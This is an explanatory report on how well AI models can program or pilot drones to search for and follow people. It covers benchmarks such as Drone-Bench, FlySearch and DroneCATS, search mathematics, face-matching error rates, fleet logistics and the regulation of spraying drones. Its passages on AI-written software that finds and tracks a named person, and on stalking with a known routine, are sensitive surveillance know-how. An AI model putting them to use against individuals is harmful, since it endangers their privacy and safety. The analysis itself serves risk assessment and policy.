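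The best of ten runs can be unrepresentative of a typical run. If a model succeeds at a sub-task one time in five, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But a real flight needs all five sub-tasks to succeed in the same attempt. If each has a one-in-five chance and the chances are independent, the whole flight succeeds with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about once in 3,000 attempts. These numbers are only an illustration, and the real chances are not independent, since a bad map also ruins navigation. Still, a model could reach the baseline on each sub-task in at least one run and almost never complete the whole job.

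How much a model's unreliability matters depends on the use. A rescue team that sends a drone into an unfamiliar building needs it to work the first time, so the model's average performance matters most. Someone who wants to misuse a drone and has plenty of time can have the model write several programs and keep one that works, and that program will keep working in similar conditions. The model's best run is therefore a better measure of the risk from that kind of misuse than its average.

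### GPT-6 Astra passes the benchmark

Bloj's *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass Andon Labs' benchmark, with better results than the baseline on all five sub-tasks. The article appeared less than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model in September 2026. *El increíble alcance del GPT-6 Astra*, from the newspaper El Colombiano, describes Andon Labs combining Astra with a drone to identify, find and follow particular people.

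According to Bloj's article, the benchmark measures whether models can write code for surveillance with a drone that anyone can buy. Astra was compared with software that Andon Labs' staff had written with coding agents. The article's summary instead describes a comparison with a human operator who had AI assistance, which makes it sound as if the model had outflown a pilot.

Astra may really be better at mapping. Its jump in spatial reasoning impressed roboticists when it was released, and according to Understanding Robots, OpenAI's launch videos included 3D models that Astra had made of a house and a car transmission. Making a 3D model of an office from video draws on similar abilities.

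A pass still requires only one good attempt at each sub-task. If Astra follows the pattern of earlier models, a model that does all five sub-tasks reliably might arrive around March 2027. This is a rough guess because the six-month lag comes from a single benchmark and may change.

Astra's maps might also be worse in other buildings, since Drone-Bench uses only one office. Another Andon Labs test would give better evidence. In that test, AI agents draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each, according to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*. A model that did well on it would be more likely to map an unfamiliar home well.

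Publishing a benchmark like Drone-Bench could itself encourage developers to make their models better at surveillance. Someone in the forum thread worried that the side that was behind might deliberately try to catch up and start a race over something nobody had been thinking about. The person who replied agreed that such evaluations are dual-use, but argued that it is better to know about a capability and that measuring it is the first step towards defending against it. Claude's progress with the robot dog gives this argument some support. Ilie and colleagues say that progress was a by-product of general improvements rather than the result of a concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics. If the same is true of drones, models would have become better at following people even without a benchmark, and fewer people would have noticed.

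### Searching outdoors in simulation

A drone looking for a missing person in an office has only a few doors to check, but outdoors it may have to search several streets and can use up its whole flight looking in the wrong places.

*FlySearch* (Pardyl, Matuszek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could find things with a drone in a realistic simulation of a forest and an American-style city. Each model was given a description of a target, such as a red pickup truck, a campsite or a lost person. At every step, the model received a picture from a camera pointing straight down and replied with how far to move in each direction. A simulated autopilot flew the drone and stopped it before collisions. To succeed, the model had to report finding the target while it was in view and no more than 10 metres below the drone.

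In each of the easier set's 400 scenes, the object was in the first picture, though it might be too small to recognise. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found it 42% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did nearly as well. Untrained people tried only the city scenes and succeeded in 67% of their attempts, compared with about 42% for Gemini in those scenes.

In the harder set, the object could be out of sight at the start, so the drone had to search for it. People succeeded 61% of the time, while the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded 6.5% of the time. Pardyl and colleagues found that people tended to follow the streets, while the models mostly wandered in random directions. GPT-4o often flew to the ground and reported an object that was not there. In one attempt, Gemini 2.0 Flash hit a building and output a message that it would give up.

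Giving the models more time did not help much. When the researchers doubled the step limit on the easier set from 10 to 20, Gemini's score fell from 42% to 39.5%. The change is small, but it suggests the models had trouble using what they had already seen. The models were also worse at spotting single people than large things such as buildings. Extra training on simulated flights made one small model much better at the easier scenes, but it still failed all of the harder ones.

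These scores are for models from 2024 and are not a good estimate of what models can do now. The results database on Stanford AIMS Lab's *FlySearch* page lists ten models, with Gemini 2.0 Flash still at the top. GPT-4o, which scored near the top in the easier scenes, was the oldest model Andon Labs tested on Drone-Bench, where newer models did far better.

The models may also have failed partly because of how they controlled the drone. *FlySearch* had them choose one movement after another, the method that Andon Labs found unworkable. A model that writes a program could have the drone sweep an area in straight lines, as ordinary survey software does, and would not need to remember where the drone had been. *FlySearch* excluded such methods because it was meant to test whether models could explore by themselves. It also did not require models to follow any target.

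More recently, *Speaking the Navigator's Language* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested specialised models trained to fly a drone from written directions, and showed that their performance depends heavily on how someone phrases those directions. The training directions were detailed, for example telling the drone to turn right and fly 30 metres to a grey rectangular building with a flat roof. The 16 people asked to write directions for the same flights wrote things like "Fly toward the building ahead."

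The navigation model OpenFly reached its destination on 63 of 203 simulated flights (31%) when given detailed directions, but on only 23 (11%) when given directions written by people. The routes and starting points were the same in both cases, so the model could fly some routes but failed to interpret people's directions for them.

Chen and colleagues then added a translator, a small general-purpose model that used a picture from the drone to rewrite a short instruction as a more detailed one for the navigation model. They trained the translator by having the drone fly different versions of an instruction and rewarding it for the versions that led to better flights. To get enough examples, they used an AI model to shorten the original directions in the style that people had used. On these shortened directions, the translator raised the success rate from 15.27% to 37.93%. This was higher than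 the success rate with the original detailed directions, perhaps because those had never been chosen for how well the navigation model could follow them.

The gain was smaller in places that neither the translator nor the navigation model had trained on, where success rose from about 5% to 21%. Chen and colleagues also tried the method with two other navigation models, but better directions did not make up for those models' limits. Neither succeeded on more than 10% of flights with any kind of directions, and one failed every flight in unfamiliar scenes.

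The paper also reports a success rate of 32.51% when the translator worked from the directions that people wrote. However, its discussion section describes the translator's performance on such directions as unmeasured, so this figure needs confirmation. In all the figures, a flight counts as successful if the drone ends within 20 metres of its goal, which is always a place. A drone that finds the right building less than half the time is not ready to look for a person, who might move. But these specialised models are generally much less capable than Astra or Fable 5, so their failures are weak evidence of what those models could do outdoors.

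### What general-purpose models add to existing drones

Many camera drones have been able to follow their owners for years without a chatbot. The owner marks a person on a phone screen, and software on the drone keeps that person in the picture while they cycle or ski. Following someone around an office, as Fable 5 did, is therefore not a new capability for drones.

These functions usually begin with the target already in view, because the owner stands in front of the drone or selects someone in the live video. Andon Labs' task began with a photograph of a person who might be in another room. The software had to find that person, tell them apart from other people, and look for them again if they went out of view. Combining these steps on an ordinary drone takes engineering work that most drone owners could not do.

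General-purpose models reduce the skill that this work requires. In the second phase of Project Fetch, a model quickly connected to an unfamiliar robot and made it move, which had taken beginners hours. A manufacturer can control what its own follow function does, for example by making it stop tracking a person who walks indoors. It has much less control over software that a customer's AI model writes, unless the drone blocks commands from outside programs.

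Drone-Bench does not measure how much AI helps people build software that finds and follows a person with a drone. Its baseline was software that people had made with AI help, so there was no group working without AI. It also did not compare the models' software with the follow function on a commercial drone. The original Project Fetch did compare people with and without AI, but they were programming a robot dog to find a ball. A useful experiment would have beginners try to build a search-and-follow system for a drone, with only some of them allowed to use AI.

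General-purpose models add little to the danger of a single flight over a neighbour's garden, because a person who wants to harass a neighbour can already buy a drone and fly it by hand. AI would probably matter more for whether someone could keep up the harassment every day. Flying by hand takes skill and attention, and the pilot can only watch one person at a time. Once software can find the target, the person who started the flight can do something else.

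The same applies to good uses. A volunteer rescue team may have a cheap drone but nobody who can program it. A model that can adapt existing software to that drone in ten minutes might help the team more than a better camera would.

### From one office to a street

Anthropic lists several limits of its drone test. The drone moved slowly, the test took place on one floor plan with few people, and nobody tested the drone outdoors in a large crowd. Changing any one of these conditions could make the results much worse.

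Face-matching software is more likely to pick out the wrong person in a crowd, even if its error rate per face stays the same. Suppose it wrongly matches one face in 1,000 to the target's photograph. In an office with ten people, including the target, there is only about a 1% chance that it will mistake someone else for the target. In a railway station with 5,000 people, it would produce about five false matches and at most one correct one. The real error rate depends on the camera and the light, and may be higher or lower than this.

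Faces are also harder to see outdoors. A small drone in a corridor films them from nearby, while a drone above a street mostly films hair, hats and umbrellas. If it flies low enough to film faces, it comes closer to cables, branches and people. If it stays higher, it may have to recognise someone by their clothes, and many people wear similar dark coats.

Losing sight of the target is a bigger problem in a street than in an office. The next person to appear from behind an office partition is probably the target, but several people may come out after the target walks behind a bus. The software could easily follow the wrong person, and the video would look like a successful flight to anyone who didn't know the target.

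When the person being followed moves fast, the software has less time to correct mistakes, and a cyclist may have turned a corner before it reacts. Wind also pushes a light drone off course. The failure in the office ended with a drone against a wall, but the same mistake above a pavement could drop the drone on someone.

Some parts of the task are easier outdoors, where a drone can usually get its position from satellites, street maps already exist, and there are few obstacles above the rooftops. The mapping problem that stopped Fable 5 in the office would matter much less over a park. Its failure to get through a doorway is not good evidence that it could not follow a jogger across open grass, which Andon Labs did not test.

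## How much ground can a group of vehicles search?

Twenty drones can sweep open country twenty times as fast as one, but the chance of finding a missing person increases by a smaller factor. On 4 square kilometres of open ground, one drone finds a motionless hiker about 7% of the time on a single battery, and twenty find the hiker about 78% of the time. Twenty drones would do much worse in a town, where many people are indoors and software mistakes some of those outdoors for the person being sought.

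### Koopman's formula

The mathematics of searching began in a US Navy research group that wanted a better way to find enemy submarines during the Second World War, according to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026). B. O. Koopman developed much of it, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains his work for people who plan rescues. For a group of identical vehicles that search at random, his formula is:

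P = 1 − exp(−nWvt/A)

- P is the probability of finding the person, provided that they are in the area.
- n is the number of vehicles.
- W is the width of the strip that each vehicle effectively searches as it moves.
- v is the speed of each vehicle.
- t is the time each vehicle spends searching.
- A is the size of the area.

The product nWvt is the area the group would sweep if no two strips overlapped. Dividing it by A gives the coverage, so a coverage of 1 means the swept area equals the whole search area. But random paths cross each other and leave gaps. To allow for this, Koopman cut the path into many short pieces, each with a small chance of passing the person. The search fails only if every piece misses, so he multiplied the chances of missing, which gives a failure probability of exp(−coverage). At a coverage of 1, a random search finds the person 63% of the time.

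Suppose a hiker is missing on 4 square kilometres of open ground. Each drone effectively searches a strip 50 metres wide, flies at 5 metres per second and has 20 minutes of searching time. Each drone sweeps 50 × 5 × 1,200 = 300,000 square metres, or 7.5% of the area. One drone therefore finds the hiker with a probability of 7%, ten drones with 53% and twenty with 78%. The second ten add about half as much as the first ten because each extra drone flies over more ground that has already been searched. Raising the probability from 78% to 95% would take another twenty drones.

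The formula uses the number of drones and the searching time only as a product, so one drone making twenty flights would also reach 78%, but it would need nearly seven hours in the air. A larger group searches faster, which may save the life of an injured hiker on a cold night.

The strip width W measures how well the camera and whoever checks its images detect the person at different distances, not the width of the camera's picture. It shrinks in fog or when the searchers are tired. *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* describes how to measure detection on land by experiment. The 50 metres in the example is an assumption. If the true figure were 25 metres, twenty drones would do no better than ten do at 50 metres.

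### Flying in rows and starting in the right place

Most organised searches use parallel sweeps, in which each vehicle flies back and forth along evenly spaced lines. This avoids much of the overlap. How much it helps depends on the sensor, so the table covers both a standard model in which detection gets worse with distance and a perfect sensor that never misses anything inside its strip.

| Drones | Coverage | Random paths | Parallel sweeps, detection fades with distance | Parallel sweeps, perfect sensor |
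|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 7% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 53% | 65% | 75% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 78% | 94% | 100% |

To find the hiker 79% of the time, a team would need 21 drones flying random paths, 14 flying parallel sweeps with the more realistic sensor, or 11 flying parallel sweeps with the perfect one. The search pattern hardly matters for a single drone, because the drone has too little time to cross its own path often.

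Parallel sweeps help less when the camera often misses people it flies over. A camera that spots someone only a quarter of the time, but over a strip four times as wide as that of a camera that never misses, has the same W. Yet at a coverage of 1, its parallel sweeps find the person 68% of the time, barely better than random paths. Errors in position have a similar effect. Once they are as large as W, the U.S. Coast Guard recommends using the random formula even for an organised search, and it suggests that this formula may be the most realistic one for real operations in general. Satellite positioning has since made it much easier to fly straight lines over the ground, but a lost person who is walking still moves relative to those lines.

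Searching the most likely places first can help even more than searching in neat rows. In an example from the Coast Guard's document, a person has a 50% chance of being inside a small central square and a 50% chance of being in the larger area around it. The searchers have a perfect sensor and can sweep half of the total area. They find the person 50% of the time if they spread their effort thinly over the whole area, and 61% of the time if they concentrate it on the half around the centre. Concentrating it on the central third lowers the figure to 46%.

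*Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026) found that, in simulated searches for people who had fallen overboard, search patterns did worse if they did not start where the person was most likely to be. *A^SAR* (2025) describes a planning program that found people sooner than parallel sweeps did in simulation. In a trial on Lake Ontario, researchers dropped a manikin in the water, let it drift for an hour, and sent a fixed-wing drone along a path the program planned from a forecast of the drift. The drone reached the manikin in 150 seconds, which was within 20% of the predicted time, though this was only one trial.

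The most relevant study for the missing hiker is *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame, 2026), which simulated 5 to 20 drones looking for people in three real cases from Yosemite National Park. The drones started with a map of likely places, based on the person's last known location, their destination, the terrain, and records of where lost people tend to go. In an area of 3.8 square kilometres, the drones found the person in about 75% to 91% of runs, depending on the set-up, and took roughly three to eight minutes.

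That is better than Koopman's formula predicts for a random search. The simulated drones flew at 50 kilometres per hour and saw a strip 30 metres wide, and trees limited their chance of noticing the person to about 40%. Under those conditions, five drones on random paths would find the person only about a third of the time, even if they flew until their 30-minute batteries ran out. Most of the improvement probably came from the map. However, there were only three cases, and the simulated drones could always communicate with each other, which real drones in mountains often cannot.

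Knowing a person's routine also reduces the number of drones needed to find them for a harmful purpose. Someone who knows where a person lives and when they leave for work has to search only a single street, and one drone is enough for that. A limit on how many drones one person may fly would therefore do little to protect someone from a former partner who knows their address and schedule.

### What changes in a town

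Koopman derived his formula for a motionless person who is equally likely to be anywhere in the area and whom the sensor always detects at close range. These assumptions roughly fit a hiker with a broken ankle on a bare hillside, but they don't fit people in a town.

Many missing people are indoors. If there is a 60% chance that the missing person is inside a building, drones over the streets cannot find them more than 40% of the time, however many drones there are. The twenty drones in the example would find them about 31% of the time. Drones sent inside would have to get through doors and map rooms, which was the hardest part of Drone-Bench. Sending them into most homes without the occupants' permission would also be illegal.

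Trees, awnings, buses and walls often hide people outdoors, which narrows the strip. If its width, W, falls from 50 to 10 metres, twenty drones have a 26% chance of finding a person who is certainly outdoors, and it takes a hundred drones to bring that chance back to 78%.

People in towns also move. In 20 minutes, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 1.8 kilometres, nearly the width of the search area if it is square. They can leave a street just before a drone arrives and enter one that a drone has just left. A team that searches each street only once may never see them, so some of the drones have to search streets again.

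Finally, the searcher has to recognise the person. The U.S. Coast Guard distinguishes detection (noticing that something is there) from recognition (deciding that it is the search target). On an empty hillside the two are almost the same, since any human shape is worth checking. In a town, people are easy to detect, but almost none of them are the person being sought.

### Fifty wrong people for every right one

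Suppose a group of drones films 50,000 people across a town, and software compares each of them with a photograph of one missing man. At the false-match rate assumed earlier for the railway station, 1 person in 1,000 (0.1%), the software will produce about 50 wrong matches. It can produce at most one right match, and only if the man is outdoors and the software recognises him. At most about 1 match in 51 (2%) will therefore be right, even though the software correctly rules out 99.9% of the other people.

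Adding drones makes this worse, because they film more people and so produce more wrong matches, while there can still be only one right match. Better software helps, but even with a false-match rate ten times lower there would be five wrong matches for each right one. Searching a smaller area is more effective. If police have good reason to think the man is among 500 people in one park, the original software will produce half a wrong match on average, and a match will be right about two times in three.

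The harm from a wrong match depends on what the searchers do next. In July 2025, Italian rescuers resumed the search for Nicola Ivaldo, a climber who had disappeared on Monviso the previous September. Drones took more than 2,600 photographs, and software flagged dozens of odd-looking things in them, as India TV (2026) reports. Some were rocks or litter, according to *Червен пиксел в снега*, a summary of a BBC report in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud. One was a red helmet, and rescuers found Ivaldo's body there. Checking the others took the team some time but harmed nobody.

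In the town example, if drones automatically follow everyone the software flags, they will follow about 50 strangers. The drones may film where these people live and whom they visit, and store the footage in a file about somebody else. The people filmed will probably never know. If the police are looking for a suspect rather than a missing man, a wrong match could also lead officers to stop someone on the street. An officer who glances at the video may well accept a wrong match, because the software picks people who look like the photograph.

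A careful person can remove many of these errors before any drone follows anyone. Checking 51 matches at one minute each takes less than an hour, which is little effort for a serious case but loses some of the speed that justified using a group of drones. Wrong matches hinder stalkers less, because a stalker usually knows the victim and can dismiss a stranger at once. The base rate mostly protects people from searches by someone who has never met them, but people who look similar may be wrongly matched.

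### Language models in charge of four drones

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well general-purpose models can search with one drone and with several. Its benchmark, DroneCATS, comes from a team at NAVER Cloud, part of a South Korean internet company. Unlike in Drone-Bench, the model chooses every movement. It receives a picture from the drone and picks one of four actions: fly towards a point in the picture, turn, stop and think, or declare that it has arrived. An attempt succeeds only if the model declares arrival when the drone is close to the target and has it in view.

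The tests with four drones compared two arrangements. In one, a single model received the pictures from all four drones and chose every drone's movements. In the other, that model sent written orders to four copies of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a Google model for robots, each of which flew one drone. The tests used the same three kinds of task for both arrangements. The easiest was to find a car with a particular number plate among four cars. In the hardest, the drones had to read numbers on three signs, and then one had to fly into the corridor marked with their sum.

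| Model | Search, one drone | Search for a moving target, one drone | Seconds per step, one drone | Moving four drones itself | Commanding four pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.5% | 47.5% | 3.5 | 50% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.5% | 40% | 2.9 | 47% | 87% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 47.5% | 50% | 2.0 | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 37.5% | 65% | 1.4 | 13% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open-weight) | 15% | 5% | 1.4 | 37% | 43% |
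| Small model that the team trained to fly | 35% | 27.5% | 0.6 | 3% | 3% |

Models did better with one drone than Andon Labs' earlier experience would suggest, since its staff had found models really bad at choosing movements. But the search task was modest. The drone started with the target behind it, typically about 16 metres away in the simulated flights, so the model mainly had to turn round, recognise the target and fly to it. Moving targets travelled at no more than 0.3 metres per second, about a fifth of walking speed. The scores are therefore little evidence of whether a model could find a person several streets away or keep up with them.

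With four drones, nearly every model did better as a commander directing separate pilots than when it moved all the drones itself. One reason is speed. When a large model moved all four drones, each round of decisions took about seven seconds, so the group moved about 8 times a minute, compared with 29 times a minute with separate pilots. Small models moving the drones themselves also often gave all four the same action.

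Some of the improvement came from the pilots rather than the arrangement, because a weak model acting as commander leaves the flying to a stronger one. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 gives the fairest comparison because it was the pilot in both arrangements, and it improved from 53% to 77%. Luck also helped, since a run counted as a success if any of the four drones declared arrival at the right place. On the hardest task, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 succeeded 80% of the time, always after working out the correct sum, while the other commanders often reached the right place by chance.

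Park and colleagues also flew small real drones indoors. Gemini 3.7 Flash found 4 of 5 stationary targets that started out of view, but it failed all ten flights with moving targets because the radio link added to its delay. The small model that the team had trained to fly succeeded in five of those ten. Over all twenty flights, the small model succeeded 11 times and Gemini 9 times, which is too small a difference to show that the small model is better overall. The small model can fit in the memory of a computer that a drone can carry, which matters more than its narrow lead. However, it was useless as a commander, so a group that ran entirely on such models would coordinate badly, even though each drone could fly well.

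For the hardest task, the team could use only two real drones, because more than two interfered with each other's Wi-Fi. Gemini succeeded as commander in five of six attempts, Claude Opus 5 in three and Qwen3.5-9B in one. In five of the nine failures, the drones did not read all three numbers.

A group of drones that follows a person through a town also has to know when two drones are looking at the same person. *AirCopBench* (Zha, Fan and colleagues) tested 40 models on more than 14,000 questions about pictures that several drones took at the same moment, such as which pedestrian in one view is the person by the traffic light in another. The best model scored about 24% below people on average. GPT-6 Astra was not tested in either benchmark and might do considerably better.

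### What limits real fleets

Rescue drones are already routine in some countries. *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* (Trong-Johansen and Huse, 2026) reports that Red Cross volunteers in Norway took part in nearly 1,500 searches with drones in 2025, or about four a day. Most rescues in the news involve one or two drones and a fairly small area. In October 2026, for example, a Missouri fire department used a drone to find someone lost in woods, whose call for help during a medical emergency had given the firefighters somewhere to start (Shiner, 2026, *Firefighters use drone to find injured person in woods*).

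The Monviso search gives a better idea of how much ground a team covers in difficult conditions. Ivaldo's phone had narrowed the search to 183 hectares (1.83 square kilometres) on the north face, and the drones photographed it in five hours, according to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*. One drone with the speed and strip width of the hiker example would sweep the same area in about two hours. Steep rock and the need for sharp pictures presumably explain much of the difference. Bad weather then kept rescuers from checking the places the software had flagged, and they reached the body three days later. Trud reports that drones also work less well in forests and dense vegetation.

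AI saved the most time after the drones had landed, by checking their photographs. At ten seconds per photograph, one person would need more than seven hours to look through all 2,600, and the software did it in an afternoon. More drones would have taken more photographs, so without such software, the time saved in the air might have been lost reviewing them.

Keeping a large group of drones in the air depends mostly on batteries and people. Suppose a rescue team wants to keep twenty drones flying for six hours. Each battery lasts 30 minutes and takes an hour to charge, and someone needs five minutes to land a drone, change its battery and check it.

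- The team needs 60 batteries, because each drone has one in use and two charging.
- It makes 240 flights, and changing the batteries takes 20 hours of work, enough to keep three or four people busy throughout.
- If one flight in 200 ends in a crash, it should expect to lose about one drone.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a team still needs staff when software flies the drones. If the law or the software also requires one pilot per drone, the team needs twenty more people. If a drone crashes on a mountain, the team loses it, but the same crash over a town centre could injure somebody.

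Delivery companies and police forces also operate fleets, but the size of those fleets is poor evidence that they can search. A delivery drone flies to a known address, and a police drone responding to an emergency call usually has a location too. A delivery company's experience with charging, bad weather and breakdowns would still help anyone trying to keep a search going.

### Ground robots

A robot on wheels or legs searches more slowly than a drone but can keep going for longer. It moves at about walking pace, and its camera is near the ground, so parked cars and hedges block much of its view. At 1.5 metres per second, with an effective search width of 20 metres, it would cover about 36,000 square metres in 20 minutes, roughly an eighth of what the drone in the hiker example covers. With a four-hour battery, it would cover more than that drone does in one flight.

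Drones and wheeled robots differ most in endurance when they stay still. A drone with several rotors uses a lot of power to hover, while a wheeled robot can stop and run little more than its camera and computer. A rescue team's robot can therefore wait beside an injured person until help arrives, but a robot could also watch someone's front door all day.

The places a vehicle can search depend on the obstacles in its way. A drone can cross a river, a fence or a traffic jam without slowing down, and it can inspect cliffs no ground robot could climb. A ground robot can go under a bridge or through an open doorway, work in winds that would ground a small drone, and carry a heavier load. Kerbs and stairs stop many wheeled robots. Legs help with stairs, but closed doors are still an obstacle for most robots. People can also block a ground robot or pick it up, which makes it easier to resist than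 a drone overhead.

A drone and a mobile robot work well together when the drone finds places worth checking and the robot inspects them closely, as in the Pennsylvania tests.

### Light shows and swarms

A light show with hundreds of drones demonstrates accurate positioning and good preparation, but it doesn't prove that someone could send hundreds of drones to search a town. In a typical show, designers work out every drone's path beforehand, and each drone follows its path using satellite positioning and a shared clock. The drones do not look for anything or respond to what happens around them. If one fails, the others carry on and leave a gap in the picture.

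The simulated drones of Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame are a swarm in the stricter sense because each drone has its own copy of the map and chooses where to go next without a central planner. After searching a place, a drone shares the result, and all the drones lower their estimate of the chance that the person is there. They lower it less where trees hide the ground, so a drone may search there again later. A penalty for flying within 300 metres of another drone keeps them from all choosing the same promising valley.

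A group of drones can also be useful without being a swarm. When a climber was stranded 77 metres up a cliff in British Columbia in September 2026, rescuers used two drones at night, one to help deliver a rope and the other to provide light (The Canadian Press, *How drones helped rescue climber stranded on B.C. cliff face*, 2026). Two people can fly such drones separately and coordinate by talking to each other. Twenty drones that each sweep their own strip of a hillside don't need to communicate with each other, and they would get most of the benefit in Koopman's formula. Coordination between the drones becomes important when the missing person moves or a drone drops out, because a person or software then has to change the plan during the flight.

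## Why do governments restrict drones that spray or drop material?

Governments restrict drones that spray or drop material for two reasons. The everyday reason is safety, because pesticide can drift into a playground and a parcel can land on a pedestrian. The other is a fear, much older than today's AI, that an aircraft made to spray crops could deliver a chemical or biological weapon. Licences mostly address accidents, while export controls address weapons.

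### The lawful trade

Farms are by far the biggest users. In early 2026, Zhu Weidong, a Chinese rural policy official, put the number of farm drones worldwide at roughly 500,000, with more than 300,000 of them in China, according to Yicai Global's *China’s First Big Policy Statement of 2026* (2026). But in a press release, the manufacturer DJI Agriculture (2026) counted over 600,000 of its own farm drones in use at the end of 2025, which is more than Zhu's total for all manufacturers. The company may be including older drones that no longer fly.

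Farm drones in China treated more than 173 million hectares in 2024, according to a Chinese white paper reported by China Daily. China has only about 130 million hectares of farmland, so the drones must have treated many fields more than once. The work brought in about 13 billion yuan ($1.8 billion), or roughly $10 per hectare, and employed nearly 500,000 people. That comes to about 26,000 yuan per person before costs, so the work is probably seasonal for many. The drones also sow seed, spread fertiliser and carry supplies.

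The American trade is much smaller but growing fast. The number of farm drones registered with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, rose from about 1,000 in January 2024 to around 5,500 in mid-2025, according to Human Progress' *Agricultural Drones Are Saving Farmers Time and Money Globally*. *UAV/UAS Commercial Operations and Authorizations*, a presentation by an FAA official (Stack, 2026), reports that by May 2026 the FAA had issued 1,909 certificates to businesses and individuals that spray or spread material by drone. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) puts the number of operators at over 2,000.

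Seven companies hold the US certificate for delivering parcels by drone, according to Stack. One company can fly in many towns, so the number of certificates is a poor measure of how often people see delivery drones overhead.

### Licences for spraying and delivery

In the United States, anyone who sprays crops from the air needs a certificate under Part 137 of the aviation rules. The FAA's *Dispensing Chemicals and Agricultural Products (Part 137) with UAS* explains that "agricultural" here includes any substance meant for pest control or for growing plants, so mosquito control and seeding also count. The FAA puts disinfectants in the same legal category as pesticides, so a company would need an agricultural certificate to disinfect stadium seats against viruses by drone.

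Drone operators must first get an exemption from rules they cannot meet, many of which date from when every aircraft had a pilot on board. They must apply at least 120 days in advance and name the pilot, the aircraft and a supervisor whom the FAA can contact. They must also argue that the flights would benefit the public and be at least as safe as flights under the ordinary rules. Drones that weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms) with their load also need an exemption from a ban on carrying hazardous material. Operators can apply for the certificate once they have been granted the exemption.

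The FAA recently made the second step easier by no longer requiring operators to send documents to a local office. *N 8900.741*, the notice that made this change, gives as a reason that farm work by drone is lower risk than the same work by crewed aircraft. A drone has no pilot on board who could die in a crash. This judgement is about flight safety and isn't evidence about deliberate misuse.

Parcel companies need an air carrier certificate, and they operate under the same part of the rules as small charter airlines.

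Both systems may soon change. In August 2025, the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. According to Jones's *Part 108 Briefing* (2026), Part 137 would no longer apply to drones. The FAA expects parcel delivery to move to the new rules as well. Lower-risk operators would need only a permit, while others would need a certificate with stricter requirements but fewer limits on their flights. The Transportation Security Administration would also get a larger role in regulating commercial drones, according to Crowell & Moring's *Securing the Skies* (2025). In March 2026, Jones expected the final rule within 90 days. It was still under review on 3 December, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

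A licensing requirement does little to stop someone who plans to hurt people, because that person will not apply for a licence. It helps indirectly by making unlicensed flights easier to report. The trade body for crop sprayers, for instance, encourages its members to report unlicensed spraying to the FAA and to the state agencies that enforce pesticide law.

### Why farm drones appear in export controls

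An export control requires a company to get its government's permission before selling certain goods abroad. Three groups of countries agree on lists of such goods, and each member enforces the lists through its own laws. None of the groups is based on a treaty.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) aims to slow the spread of missiles, which it defines to include unmanned aircraft. In 1993, its members extended it to cover missiles that could carry chemical or biological weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020). The strictest controls apply to systems that can carry 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometres, which excludes ordinary farm drones. Members have more discretion over other items, including unmanned aircraft designed or modified to deliver aerosols. The United States added these aircraft to its own control list when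 it adopted a set of MTCR revisions, according to *Export administration regulations*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons, and its list includes certain spraying systems for unmanned aircraft. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, and it lists some unmanned aircraft for how they fly, whether or not they can spray. Dual-use goods are products developed for commercial purposes that may also have military uses (Australian Government, 2024). A crop sprayer, for example, releases liquid from the air in the same way whatever the liquid is, so export officials cannot tell a harmless sprayer from a dangerous one by looking at the machine and have to consider who is buying it and why.

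These lists influence laws well beyond the countries that negotiate them. The EU's control list implements all three, according to EU Monitor's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2021). Kenya's parliament has been considering a similar law, *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026), but its definition of "means of delivery" covers only systems "specifically designed" to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A farm drone would not meet that definition, because its makers designed it for crops. The American entry for aerosol delivery does not require that a system be designed to deliver weapons. Kenya's narrower wording spares farmers and exporters a lot of paperwork, but it depends on officials finding out when somebody intends to use an ordinary product as a weapon.

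### Looser rules for exports, tighter rules for imports

In January 2026, the United States relaxed its controls on drone exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let companies export some spraying drones and long-range cargo drones to certain allies under a standing exception. It also dropped the licence requirement for many less capable commercial drones going to most Wassenaar members, noting that these drones were already widely available from other countries. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026) reports that the bureau also noted how much the industry had changed in recent years.

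The Bureau of Industry and Security went further with a second rule in August, which raised the flight time at which national security controls apply to certain drones from 30 minutes to three hours. It kept its controls on sales to military users. A drone can be subject to export controls for several reasons at once, so one that is below the new threshold may still need a licence because it can spray.

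The argument from availability is about whether a control works. If the US government refuses a buyer who can order a similar drone from a Chinese manufacturer the same day, an American company loses a sale and nobody is protected. Availability doesn't change how dangerous the drone is, so these changes are not an official finding that spraying drones are safe. The argument is weaker for more specialised machines, which may be why the January rule relaxed controls on spraying drones only for allies.

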